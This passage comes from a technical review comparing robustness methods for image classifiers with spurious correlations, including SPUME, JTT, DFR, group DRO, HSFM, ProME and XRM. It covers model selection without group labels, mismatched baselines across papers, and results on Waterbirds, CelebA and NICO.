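| MLDG | Loss on another labelled domain | Whole network |
| Adaptive Risk Minimization | Loss after adapting to an unlabelled batch | Network and adaptation procedure |
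| Meta-Weight-Net | Loss on a clean, class-balanced set | Rule that turns losses into weights |
| MAPLE, GSR | Loss on group-labelled images | Weight of each training image |
| HSFM | Loss on the hardest validation images | Features of the support images |
| Bilevel group DRO | Worst-group validation loss | Feature extractor and robustness settings |

Only SPUME estimates spuriousness explicitly, with a score for each class and attribute. Bi-PG-DRO estimates which group an image belongs to, but it chooses these estimates to lower the validation loss, not to be accurate. The other methods respond to a spurious attribute only through the errors it causes on held-out images or another domain. They can correct for a cue that no caption mentions, such as the metal token on an X-ray, if some of those images break the correlation. If the token accompanies the disease in every held-out image, relying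 on it lowers the held-out loss, and the outer level will reinforce that reliance.

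## Choosing a model when the groups are not labelled

Training produces a network after every epoch for each combination of learning rate, penalty and other settings, and researchers must choose one of them. If the validation images have group labels, the natural choice is the network with the highest worst-group accuracy. Without group labels, researchers usually choose the network with the highest average validation accuracy, which can undo the benefit of robust training.

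### How average accuracy selects the shortcut

Suppose a team is choosing between two networks using 1,000 validation images with the same skew as the Waterbirds training set. Network A relies heavily on the background, and network B relies mostly on the bird.

| Group | Images | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 730 | 99% | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 38 | 65% | 88% |
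| Waterbird on land | 12 | 65% | 88% |
| Waterbird on water | 220 | 99% | 95% |
| Average accuracy | | 97.3% | 94.7% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 65% | 88% |

Choosing the model with the higher average accuracy gives network A, although its worst-group accuracy is 23 points lower than network B's. Network B would have the higher average only if more than about 15% of the validation images had the unusual background.

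Real networks show the same conflict. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which introduced JTT, reports that ERM reaches 97.3% accuracy on average and 72.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds, while JTT reaches 93.3% and 86.7%. But the 97.3% average for ERM weights each test group by its share of the training set. The plain average over the balanced test images, calculated from the four group accuracies in the paper, is 85.9%. JTT's plain average must be higher, because it scores at least 86.7% in every group.

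Because the standard Waterbirds validation set is balanced, choosing the model with the highest average accuracy on it would tend to favour the more robust network, without using any group labels.

### Pseudo-unbiased accuracy

LBC and SPUME replace average accuracy with *pseudo-unbiased accuracy*, which uses the attributes detected in the captions. For LBC, Zheng and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{pu}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal A} \mathrm{Acc}(D^a),$$

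where $\mathcal A$ is the set of detected attributes and $D^a$ contains the validation images whose captions mention attribute $a$. Every attribute counts equally, however many images it describes.

In the example above, suppose each caption correctly mentions either "water" or "forest". The "water" set has 220 waterbirds and 38 landbirds, and both networks classify 94.0% of it correctly. On the "forest" set, network A scores 98.5% and network B 94.9%. The averages are 96.2% and 94.4%, so this metric still selects network A. Most of the images with each word belong to one class, so images of the other class barely affect the average.

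Splitting each set by class as well gives

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|\,|\mathcal A|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal C}\sum_{a \in \mathcal A} \mathrm{Acc}(D^{c,a}),$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the set of classes and $D^{c,a}$ contains the images of class $c$ with attribute $a$. Network A now scores $(99+65+65+99)/4 = 82.0\%$ and network B 91.5%, so the metric selects network B. On skewed validation data, the split by class is essential.

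Accuracy is undefined for pairs with no validation images, such as waterbird and "frisbee" if no waterbird caption contains that word. The instructions that Zheng and colleagues published with SPUME's code don't cover this case. An implementation could leave empty pairs out or count them as zero. The choice doesn't affect which network is selected, because the same pairs are empty for every candidate, so counting them as zero instead of leaving them out multiplies all the scores by the same factor. It would affect comparisons between datasets or captioners.

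Pairs with very few images are a bigger problem. The 144 Waterbirds attributes and two classes make 288 pairs. If validation captions yield 4.3 attributes per image, as the training captions do, a pair has about 18 images on average, and pairs with rare attributes have far fewer. When a pair has only one image, that image changes the score by 0.35 points through that pair alone, compared with 0.08 points in a plain average over the 1,199 validation images. With such a noisy score, luck will partly determine which of 100 epochs is chosen as the best.

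The metric also fails if the captions never mention the attribute that matters. Suppose they mention only "branch" and "wing", which are unrelated to the background. Each pair then has the same mix of backgrounds as its class, and the scores return to about 97% for network A and 95% for network B. If some words separate the backgrounds perfectly and the rest are unrelated to them, network B scores higher only if at least 22% of the words are of the first kind.

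The results for LBC are consistent with this. Choosing the model with validation group labels instead adds only 0.8 points on Waterbirds, where the validation set is balanced and many criteria would work. It adds 6.2 points on CelebA, where blond men are rare in the validation set and most of the detected words probably have little to do with gender.

### The value of validation labels to JTT and DFR

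*Just Train Twice* tuned JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO twice, once for average validation accuracy and once for worst-group validation accuracy. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over a fixed fraction of the training images, those with the highest losses. None of the three methods uses group labels during training. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
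|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Later papers take their JTT results with and without group labels from here. Both sets of results use the same training procedure and differ only in the criterion for choosing the settings and stopping point. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker $\ell_2$ penalty and more epochs, conditions under which a network fits every training image and extra weight on the rare ones stops mattering.

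The drops for JTT are 24 and 41 points. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) cites a lower range, 10% to 25%, for choosing the stopping point by average validation accuracy. Tuning for the average can change all the other settings too, which may explain the larger drops. All six results from tuning for average accuracy are below the ERM results that Zheng and colleagues list, 66.4% on Waterbirds and 45.7% on CelebA.

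JTT doesn't need many validation labels. When tuned on a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), it still reached 86.9% accuracy on the worst group, though this fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth of the set gave 82.2%, although it would contain only about nine blond men. A team may therefore gain more from labelling a hundred images than from refining a label-free criterion. However, a random tenth of the Waterbirds validation set includes about 13 waterbirds on land, while the same number of images drawn with the training set's skew would include one or two.

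Zheng and colleagues list JTT tuned without group labels as having an average accuracy of 93.3% on Waterbirds and a gap of 30.8 points. That average matches the one *Just Train Twice* reports for the network tuned with group labels. The network tuned for average accuracy should have a higher average, because JTT reduces to ERM when its extra weight is 1, and ERM reached 97.3%. The 30.8-point gap therefore seems to combine results from two different networks.

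DFR is harder to assess. Yazdan Parast and colleagues list it at 92.3% on Waterbirds with validation group labels, and Qiao and colleagues list it at 92.9%. The LBC comparison gives 77.4% without group labels, but the origin of this figure is less clear than the origin of JTT's. Removing the labels also changes DFR's training procedure as well as model selection.

The 15-point difference between 77.4% and 92.3% also comes from two different papers. Within the LBC comparison, validation labels raise DFR only from 77.4% to 80.2% on Waterbirds, though from 46.0% to 69.4% on CelebA. Much of the remaining difference on Waterbirds may come from which images were used to refit the last layer. Balancing only the classes in the standard Waterbirds validation set would almost balance the groups too, so refitting on it should give a result close to that of ordinary DFR. A score of 77.4% suggests that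 the layer was refitted on skewed images, probably from the training set.

### The selection mismatch in SPUME's comparison

The SPUME results come from networks chosen by pseudo-unbiased accuracy, while the JTT results they were compared with come from networks chosen by average validation accuracy. The table lists the available Waterbirds results for JTT and the two caption-based methods, again as worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

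| Training method | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by pseudo-unbiased accuracy | Chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 62.5 | – | 86.7 |
| LBC | – | 87.3 | 88.1 |
| SPUME | – | 85.9 | – |

SPUME scores 23.4 points higher than JTT when the JTT model is selected without group labels, but slightly lower when it is selected with them. On this dataset, selecting by pseudo-unbiased accuracy instead of group labels lowers LBC's score by only 0.8 points. If JTT's score fell by the same amount, JTT would match SPUME, and SPUME's whole lead would come from model selection. JTT's score could fall further, though, because LBC trains on groups built from the same captions that the metric uses.

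The weighting of the average may widen the mismatch. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) weights test groups by their training shares. If it weighted validation groups the same way, its tuning criterion restored the skew that the balanced validation set had removed. SPUME's metric, by contrast, benefits directly from the balance. JTT might then have done much better without group labels if it had been tuned with an unweighted average.

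Researchers could separate the effects of training and selection by training the same number of candidate networks with each of ERM, JTT and SPUME, then applying every selection criterion to every method's candidates. They should include ERM with a cosine head as a fourth method, since that head accounts for nearly half of SPUME's gain over plain ERM. Comparing methods under one criterion would then show the effect of training, and comparing criteria within one method would show the effect of selection. Researchers would need to caption the validation set only once for all the methods.

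The experiment should also use a skewed validation set. A 632-image set containing all the validation images with the usual background, plus 25 landbirds on water and 7 waterbirds on land, would reproduce the skew of the Waterbirds training set. This would show whether selecting by pseudo-unbiased accuracy can find a robust network when the validation set doesn't already favour one.

### Ranking networks after refitting the last layer

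A network's score can also mislead if its last layer is going to be replaced. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, argue that anyone who plans to refit the last layer, as in DFR, should rank the candidates after refitting. Their method trains the network without group labels but needs them on the validation set, so it does not solve the problem of choosing without labels. It works as follows:

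1. Train the network for five epochs with a centroid classifier based on cosine similarity. The centroids are the *prototypes* of the method's name.
2. Compute each training image's *prototype margin*, its cosine with the prototype of its own class minus its cosine with that of the other class. Split the training images at the median margin into two halves, called environments.
3. Continue training on the average loss of the two environments, with penalties for differences between them.
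4. Save the network at fixed points, and also keep the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy before refitting.
5. Freeze each saved feature extractor, fit a group-balanced last layer to the validation images, and keep the combination with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

In the two-number model with a background feature of size 3, a waterbird on water has a margin of 2 and a waterbird on land a margin of −1.6. Images that contradict the shortcut therefore land in the low-margin half. They remain a minority there, however, because Waterbirds has only 240 of them and each half holds about 2,400 images. (Wang and colleagues report a share of 68%, which must refer to a set with more such images, evidently the test images in their plot.)

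One of the penalties is the variance of the two environments' losses. With losses of 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, and adding these gives 0.6, the worse loss. Reducing both therefore limits the worse environment's loss. Wang and colleagues extend this guarantee to the true groups only if each group closely resembles one of the environments. Waterbirds on land make up at most 2.3% of either environment, so the bound can't guarantee more than 2.3% accuracy for that group.

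The controlled experiments used different ways of training the network, followed by the same refitting and selection. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with the spread over three runs.

| Training variant | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Split by margin | 78.9 ± 3.6 | 90.3 ± 1.8 |
| Split by loss | 81.2 ± 1.1 | 91.6 ± 1.2 |
| Split by margin, no penalties | 73.0 ± 1.0 | 90.7 ± 1.7 |
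| Split by margin from a separate, frozen network | 69.0 ± 3.4 | 90.6 ± 1.0 |

The variants differ by up to 12.2 points before refitting but only 1.3 afterwards, which is within the spread between runs, and the standard version drops from second place to last. On CivilComments, the range shrinks from 10.0 points to 0.3. These results support the claim that scores before refitting are a poor guide to the final classifier, and suggest that the margins and penalties contribute little to the final result on Waterbirds. In another comparison, splitting by margin scored 90.3% and splitting by ERM loss scored 86.8%, but the prototypes in that comparison used group labels from the training set.

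The score before refitting can mislead. In a single run, a network trained on a split by ERM loss scored 85.4% before refitting and gained 0.9 points, while ProME's network started at 72.3% and gained 19.5, finishing higher.

On CelebA, Wang and colleagues kept the refitting the same and varied the set of candidates. A single saved network reached 86.9%, the best of several saved at fixed points reached 89.3%, and the best of a random selection reached 89.9%. More candidates seem to help, although the differences are close to the sampling error for 180 blond men. Neither experiment compares choosing from the same candidates by their scores before refitting with choosing by their scores afterwards, which would directly measure the benefit of the new ranking.

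The ranking also has a weakness, because ProME fits each last layer to the full validation set and then scores it on the same images. A layer with 2,048 inputs per class can fit 1,199 images closely, so the score may reflect fit more than accuracy on new images. Qiao and colleagues split the validation set in two for this reason. ProME already uses five-fold cross-validation to set the penalty on the last layer, so ranking the networks by those held-out scores would be an easy fix.

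With ProME's feature extractor fixed, a group-balanced last layer scores 73.8% on Waterbirds when fitted to training images and 92.5% when fitted to validation images. Both versions use group labels, so the 18.7-point difference comes from which images are used. This is another reason not to attribute all of the difference between DFR's 77.4% and 92.3% to group labels.

ProME averages 87.0% worst-group accuracy over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for GSR, the next best method with the same access to labels. Most of that lead comes from CivilComments, where ProME scores 78.7% and GSR 71.7%. On Waterbirds, ProME scores 93.1% and GSR 92.9%. On CelebA, they score 89.3% and 87.0%, both below SSA's 89.8%. The baseline figures come from earlier papers with their own training and selection procedures, so this comparison has the same kind of mismatch as SPUME's. ProME's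 Waterbirds figure is an average over three runs. Over ten runs it falls to 92.5%, just below the published result for DFR.

XRM, in the same comparison, is more relevant to a team without any group labels because it infers the groups and passes them to group DRO. It averages 83.1% over the three datasets, against 83.4% for group DRO with true group labels, and reaches 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. It is therefore a much stronger label-free baseline than JTT tuned for average accuracy.

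## How meta-learning compares with group-robust training

### Reported accuracies by label access

The table sorts the methods by how many group labels they use. It gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, all with a ResNet-50.

| Group labels used | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation sets | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | Sagawa and colleagues |
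| Validation set, for fitting | DFR | 92.3 | 88.3 | Yazdan Parast and colleagues, copied from an earlier paper |
| Validation set, for choosing a model | JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | *Just Train Twice* |
| Validation set, for choosing a model | HSFM | 93.1 | 89.2 | Yazdan Parast and colleagues, own runs |
| None | SPUME with BLIP | 85.7 | 86.0 | Zheng and colleagues, own runs |
| None | SPUME with ViT-GPT2 | 85.9 | 84.4 | Zheng and colleagues, own runs |
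| None | LBC | 87.3 | 81.2 | The LBC paper, own runs |
| None | MaskTune | 86.4 | 78.0 | The LBC paper |
| None | XRM with group DRO | 88.1 | 89.1 | Wang and colleagues, copied from an earlier paper |

On Waterbirds, SPUME trails group DRO by 5.5 to 5.7 points. If the worst group is one of the two waterbird groups for both methods, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On CelebA, SPUME trails by 2.9 to 4.5 points, but the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the two methods could be equally good there, even though group DRO used the gender label of every photograph.

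Methods that use more group labels aren't always more accurate. DFR and HSFM use group labels only from the validation set and do about as well as group DRO. XRM uses no group labels and comes within half a point of the best CelebA result in the table.

No experiment compares SPUME with group DRO on Waterbirds or CelebA. Zheng and colleagues compare the two only on NICO. On the other two datasets, they compare SPUME with other methods that had no group labels, and SPUME scores highest on both. DivDis, which trains several classifiers that disagree with each other and then selects one, is second on Waterbirds with 81.0%. It scores 55.0% on CelebA, where MaskTune is second with 78.0%.

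SPUME's lead on Waterbirds depends on which baselines the table includes. The table omits MaskTune, which the same team's LBC paper lists at 86.4% on Waterbirds. That is slightly above SPUME, but the difference is well within the 1.9-point spread between MaskTune's runs. SPUME's lead over other label-free methods is therefore solid on CelebA, among the methods in its own paper, but not on Waterbirds. XRM's figures are higher than SPUME's on both datasets, by about one standard error each.

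### Why the rows are not like for like

The papers report different ERM baselines. On Waterbirds, the baseline is 66.4% for SPUME and 74.6% for HSFM. The spread is wider on CelebA, with 45.7% for SPUME, 30.6% for HSFM and 46.9% in Wang and colleagues' table. All of these baselines use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the differences must come from training settings, the choice of epoch or the data.

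The training data differ on CelebA. In the class-balanced training set that Yazdan Parast and colleagues describe, 64.8% of the women are blond, compared with 24.2% in the full set. The rule "women are blond, men are not" is therefore right on 71.5% of the training images instead of 55.1%. But balancing the classes should also make the classifier less likely to predict "non-blond" for ambiguous images, which should improve accuracy on blond men, as it did in the experiments of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues.

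Surprisingly, then, ERM scores 15 points lower in the HSFM paper than in the SPUME paper. Its average accuracy in the HSFM paper, 95.8%, is about what ERM reaches after training on the full set, so the network may not have been trained on the balanced subset. Either way, HSFM's 58.6-point gain on CelebA is measured against an unusually weak baseline.

Many of the other rows are copied from other papers. Yazdan Parast and colleagues follow the experimental settings of the paper on DaC, a method that recombines parts of images, so they took their figures for group DRO, DFR and JTT from it. But the group DRO figures exactly match those of Sagawa and colleagues, including the error margins. If they are the same results, HSFM and its group DRO baseline were trained on different versions of CelebA.

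Sagawa and colleagues report a binomial standard error of 2.3 points for group DRO on CelebA, but the HSFM table lists the same "± 2.3" under a caption that describes the spread over three training runs. This makes group DRO look more than ten times as variable between runs as HSFM, whose margin is ± 0.2.

Copying results between papers can also lead to different reported accuracies for the same method. Wang and colleagues list EIIL at 78.7% on Waterbirds, while Garg and colleagues list it at 87.3%. That difference is larger than most of the differences between methods in either table.

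The size of HSFM's lead also depends on which methods it is compared with. Its paper reports the best CelebA result among methods that train without group labels, and the next best in its table is DDB at 85.8%. The table omits CnC, a contrastive method with the same access to labels, although the paper lists CnC's running time. Wang and colleagues report 88.8% for CnC on CelebA, which is 0.4 points below HSFM and less than the effect of one photograph in a group of 180.

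### Gains over each paper's own ERM

Comparing each method with the ERM network in its own paper removes some of these differences. The table gives the gain in points and the share of ERM's worst-group errors that the method removes. For SPUME with BLIP on Waterbirds, the error rate falls from 33.6% to 14.3%, a reduction of 57%.

| Method | ERM, Waterbirds | Gain | Errors removed | ERM, CelebA | Gain | Errors removed |
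|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 63.7 | 27.7 | 76% | 47.8 | 41.1 | 79% |
| HSFM | 74.6 | 18.5 | 73% | 30.6 | 58.6 | 84% |
| SPUME with BLIP | 66.4 | 19.3 | 57% | 45.7 | 40.3 | 74% |
| SPUME with ViT-GPT2 | 66.4 | 19.5 | 58% | 45.7 | 38.7 | 71% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO removes the largest share of the errors, and HSFM removes a larger share than SPUME. SPUME gains slightly more points than HSFM, but HSFM started 8.2 points higher and had less room to improve. On CelebA, SPUME gains 40.3 points, close to group DRO's 41.1, from a similar baseline. This is probably the best evidence for SPUME, because it did this without labels for 182,637 photographs.

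Gains are still a rough measure because they vary with the network. Yazdan Parast and colleagues also ran HSFM on three other networks, among them ConvNeXt and CLIP. On Waterbirds, HSFM raises worst-group accuracy by 18.5 points with a ResNet-50, by 9.9 with ConvNeXt, a more recent architecture (from 82.7% to 92.6%), and by 12.1 with a linear classifier on CLIP features (from 68.4% to 80.5%). It removes 73%, 57% and 38% of the worst-group errors, respectively. A one-point difference between SPUME's gain and HSFM's therefore does not show which method is better. Nearly half of SPUME's gain on Waterbirds also comes from its cosine head, which any of the other methods could adopt.

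Worst-group accuracy also doesn't measure losses in the other groups. On CelebA, SPUME with BLIP has an accuracy gap of 4.1 points, which implies an average accuracy of 90.1%, down from 95.5% for ERM. On a test set of 19,962 photographs, that means about 1,080 more mistakes overall, but at least 70 more correct answers among the 180 blond men. HSFM's average falls by a similar 5.2 points, while group DRO's falls by only 2.0, from 94.9% to 92.9%. If the attribute is known and labelled, group DRO therefore seems to achieve its robustness on CelebA with a smaller loss in average accuracy.

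On Waterbirds, SPUME's average accuracy rises from 90.2% to between 91.8% and 92.8%. This is because half of the images in the balanced test set have the unusual background, so gains on them have a large effect on the average.

### Independent comparisons

A study that reruns several methods under one protocol avoids most of these problems. The most relevant recent one is *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which compares five methods but no meta-learning. Two of them are group DRO and DFR. The other three come from research on explaining a network's decisions:

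- P-ClArC estimates the direction in feature space that corresponds to the spurious attribute and removes it from every feature vector.
- RR-ClArC estimates the same direction and adds a penalty to the loss when the prediction is sensitive to it.
- CFKD generates altered versions of the images that change the network's prediction. A teacher judges whether the true class has changed as well, and the images where it has not join the training data under their original label.

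The conditions were much harsher than on Waterbirds. Most experiments used 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each minority group. In the "symmetric" experiments, the attribute matched the class in 98% of the images in each class. In the "asymmetric" ones, one class had this skew and the other was evenly split. The networks were smaller (ResNet-18) and started from random weights. Each method then had to repair the same biased network.

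The first row of the table averages all nine experiments, and the other rows show how much the results vary. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides in which the hospital's staining correlates with cancer. Follicles contains microscope images in which a follicle's size correlates with its growth stage.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | No repair | Group DRO | DFR | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
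| Average of nine experiments | 22.3 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 |
| CelebA, hair and gender, symmetric | 38.2 | 39.4 | 35.8 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 |
| CelebA, smile and watermark, asymmetric | 1.0 | 42.7 | 1.5 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 75.6 | 60.5 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Group DRO and DFR reach 88% to 89% on the standard CelebA benchmark but make almost no difference in the hair-colour experiment here. The most obvious reason is that this training set has only eight images of the minority group, blond men, while the standard one has 1,387. DFR had to fit its last layer to 32 images from the training set, eight from each group, because the *Reproducibility study* gave every method the same data. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it did best of all.

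CFKD ranked first without using group labels, but it needs a teacher to judge four altered images for every training and validation image, or about 4,000 judgements for a dataset of 1,000 images. In the experiments, the teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, which a team with a biased dataset would not have. A human expert could replace the network, but this would take much more work than labelling the backgrounds of 1,000 photographs.

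A minority group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing a model was largely luck. In one experiment, group DRO's average accuracy over the groups was higher with automatically estimated labels (64.2%) than with the true labels (61.3%). The *Reproducibility study* attributes such reversals to unreliable model selection.

These conditions would probably be hard for SPUME too, because it fills each support and query set with ten images of a class that share a caption word. Eight minority images are too few to fill one set.

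Rankings carry over only partly from one benchmark to another in the table of Wang and colleagues, which lists 13 methods besides ERM on three datasets. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.5 between Waterbirds and CelebA and about 0.35 between Waterbirds and the text dataset CivilComments. SSA is first on CelebA and seventh on Waterbirds, while AFR, a reweighting method, is sixth on Waterbirds and twelfth on CelebA. Some of these changes in rank are noise, because many of the methods lie within a point or two of each other. The reversals in the *Reproducibility study* are far too large to be noise. CFKD is first by 19 points on the smile experiment and last on Camelyon17, 39 points behind group DRO.

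The *Reproducibility study* notes that several earlier benchmark studies, including *Change is Hard*, also often gave mixed results, with ERM sometimes doing as well as the remedies or better. A method's lead on Waterbirds, whichever family the method belongs to, is therefore weak evidence that it will lead on a new dataset.

SPUME has had less independent scrutiny than group DRO, DFR or JTT. Yazdan Parast and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and the *Reproducibility study* all omit it, although their papers appeared in 2026, two years after SPUME. All of its figures in the tables above come from the team that developed it. The code is public, so another group could easily rerun it on Waterbirds.

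### Practical costs

Annotation is the main burden of group DRO, and it grows with the size of the dataset. If an annotator needs three seconds per image, labelling the background of all 5,994 training and validation images in Waterbirds takes five hours. Labelling the 182,637 photographs in CelebA takes 152 hours, and its validation set alone takes 17. SPUME replaces this work with captioning, which takes 9.7 minutes of computing time on the Waterbirds training set and 4.6 hours on CelebA's. For a dataset as small as Waterbirds, a team that already knows which attribute matters saves little time by avoiding labels.

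Training times vary widely. Yazdan Parast and colleagues give these for Waterbirds, in minutes on one A100 GPU, after ERM training:

| HSFM | DFR | MaskTune | DaC | JTT | CnC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 4 | 6.5 | 18.9 | 58 | 85 |

Only the HSFM figure is their own measurement, and the others again come from the DaC paper. The order still makes sense, because HSFM and DFR work on a frozen feature extractor, while JTT trains a second network from scratch. HSFM's speed advantage over DFR is less meaningful, since fitting a linear layer to a few hundred feature vectors should take seconds once the vectors are computed. Group DRO takes about as long as ordinary training. SPUME retrains the whole feature extractor, so it belongs with the slower methods, but Zheng and colleagues don't report its training time in minutes.

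The time for one run understates a method's total training time if tuning takes many runs. HSFM has seven settings, and none has the same value on all four benchmarks. The support set ranges from 16 to 1,024 images per class and the outer learning rate from 0.01 to 1. The settings also change with the network. On CelebA, the hard set has 256 images per class for a ResNet-50 and eight for ConvNeXt. Trying every combination of three values per setting would take 2,187 runs, or 52 hours on Waterbirds at 1.43 minutes each. Choosing among them would require group labels on the validation set.

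By contrast, DFR needs only one setting beyond the usual training settings, the strength of the penalty on the last layer. JTT adds a stopping point and an extra weight to the usual ones. Group DRO adds a step size for the group weights and the size margin $C$, and it depends heavily on the $\ell_2$ penalty.

SPUME has about as many settings as HSFM, including the captioner, the number of images per set, the number of tasks and the scale $\tau$. But Zheng and colleagues used the same values for Waterbirds and CelebA, which suggests its settings need less adjustment. They set $\tau$ to 5 on both, 10 on NICO and 50 on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, setting $\tau$ to 1 or 100 made the classifier less robust, and they recommend values between 5 and 50.

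SPUME's clearest practical advantage is that it can handle many attributes. With group DRO, ten binary attributes and two classes would make 2,048 groups, and the Waterbirds training set has an average of only 2.3 images per group. SPUME uses one pair of attributes per class at a time, so a long list of attributes doesn't cause this shortage of images. A full run makes 16,000 attribute draws per class. If the draws were even, each of the 144 Waterbirds words would be drawn about 111 times and each of the 345 CelebA words about 46 times.

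The benefit of a longer attribute list is less clear. BLIP finds about twice as many attributes on CelebA as ViT-GPT2, and Zheng and colleagues take SPUME's higher accuracy with BLIP as a sign that more attributes lead to a more robust classifier. But the difference is 1.6 points, or about three photographs of blond men, and on Waterbirds SPUME is more accurate with ViT-GPT2.

### Choosing a method

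A team with full group labels for the attribute it worries about should use them. Sampling the groups equally is the simplest baseline, and DFR takes a few minutes more. Group DRO with strong regularisation is worth trying next, especially if average accuracy also matters. No published result favours SPUME for a single, known and labelled attribute.

For a small labelled set, DFR is the natural first choice if the smallest group has around a hundred images, as in the Waterbirds validation set. The results with eight images per group are a reason not to use far fewer than that. When the minority groups in the training data are small, the labelled set should consist of images the network was not trained on. Wang and colleagues gained 18.7 points by refitting on validation images for Waterbirds, whose smallest training group has 56 images, but only 1.8 points for CelebA, whose smallest has 1,387.

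The team has to hold out some of the labelled images to measure the result. With about 50 held-out images per group, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of five percentage points. If there are too few labelled images for both training and measurement, it is probably better to train several networks without group labels, for example with JTT, and use all the labelled images to choose among them.

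When a team has no group labels, SPUME, LBC and XRM with group DRO are all reasonable candidates, and the evidence doesn't clearly show which is best. XRM has the highest reported figures. SPUME and LBC also produce a list of attributes that a person can read, but they depend on a captioning model whose captions mention the spurious cue, so they suit everyday photographs better than X-rays. The comparison should also include ERM with balanced classes and a cosine head, because it takes almost no extra effort and may achieve much of the gain. With any of these methods, the team must label at least some images by group to measure worst-group accuracy.

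The case for a caption-based method is strongest when there are many possible spurious attributes, because group DRO then has too few images per group and DFR can only balance attributes that someone has labelled. Before training, someone should check the highest-scoring words and remove those that describe the class itself, such as "blonde" on CelebA. If one or two of the remaining attributes look especially harmful, labelling them in a few hundred images makes it possible to use DFR. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA can't confirm the advantage of SPUME's longer list of attributes, since each benchmark measures robustness to only one.

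## Tests on spurious attributes not seen in training

SPUME trains a classifier against a hundred or more attributes in the hope that it will also cope with spurious attributes that nobody listed. Waterbirds and CelebA can't test this. Other experiments come closer, but what counts as a new attribute differs between them.

### Four meanings of "new"

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| An attribute present in training but unlabelled | The training photographs show birds on water and on land, but nobody recorded which |
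| A new value of a familiar attribute | After training on water and land backgrounds, the classifier meets birds on snow |
| A different kind of attribute | Training reduced reliance on the background, but the network also uses an object next to the bird |
| A new task with its own shortcut | The network has to learn cats and dogs from a few photographs in which every cat is on a sofa |

SPUME's results on Waterbirds and CelebA cover spurious attributes that were unlabelled in training but not absent from it. SPUME had no group labels, but its word list for Waterbirds included "water" and "forest", so its tasks could vary the background directly.

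If no training image shows snow, the network can't have learned to associate snow with a class. It may still misclassify images with snow, either because it represents snow much like water or because it handles unfamiliar images badly in general. Lower accuracy on new backgrounds therefore doesn't prove that the network relies on a spurious correlation.

Group DRO offers no guarantee for attribute values not seen in training, such as snow backgrounds in bird images, because they lie outside its ambiguity set. It can partly protect against an unlabelled attribute closely related to a labelled one, as it did for gender on CelebA when Sagawa and colleagues trained it with lipstick labels.

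### New contexts in NICO

NICO tests mainly for new values. Its animal images carry 33 context labels, and the training, validation and test images of each class show different contexts. Running dogs, for example, are in the validation set and dogs in the street are in the test set. There are 10,298 training, 642 validation and 894 test images. Zheng and colleagues report average test accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy on NICO (%) |
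|---|---|
| REx | 74.3 |
| ERM | 75.9 |
| Group DRO | 77.6 |
| Mixup | 80.3 |
| JiGen | 85.0 |
| DecAug | 85.2 |
| SIFER | 86.2 |
| SPUME with ViT-GPT2 | 88.2 |
| SPUME with BLIP | 89.2 |

With 894 test images, each score has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.5 points. SPUME's lead of 10.6 to 11.6 points over group DRO is far too large to be sampling error. Its lead over SIFER, which suppresses features that a network's early layers can compute easily, is 2.0 to 3.0 points, or between one and two standard errors. Group DRO's lead over ERM is less than one standard error, as one might expect when the test contexts lie outside its ambiguity set.

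The group DRO figure probably comes from another paper, because Zheng and colleagues used published results where they could and give error margins for SIFER and SPUME but not for group DRO or ERM. The likely sources are the papers on DecAug (2021) and SIFER (2023), whose data split they follow. They state that all methods compared on a dataset used the same feature extractor, here a ResNet-18, and that all models started from ImageNet weights. The statement about ImageNet weights is less certain to cover results taken from other papers.

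The set-up has a large effect on NICO results. The LBC paper lists ERM at 42.6%, 33 points below the ERM result here, and a lack of pretraining could explain the gap. Group DRO's 77.6% suggests it started from pretrained weights, but its learning rate, number of epochs and tuning could still differ from SPUME's.

Even if the set-ups match, the table doesn't show how much SPUME's tasks contribute. JiGen, which trains a network to classify images and solve jigsaw puzzles made from them, gains 9.1 points over ERM, about two-thirds of SPUME's largest gain. Zheng and colleagues didn't run ERM with a cosine head or SPUME with random tasks on NICO. On Waterbirds, the cosine head and random tasks accounted for most of SPUME's gain over ERM.

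The criterion for choosing a model is not a problem on NICO, where SPUME used plain validation accuracy, as the other methods did. The validation images also show contexts missing from training, so choosing by accuracy favors networks that cope with new contexts in general.

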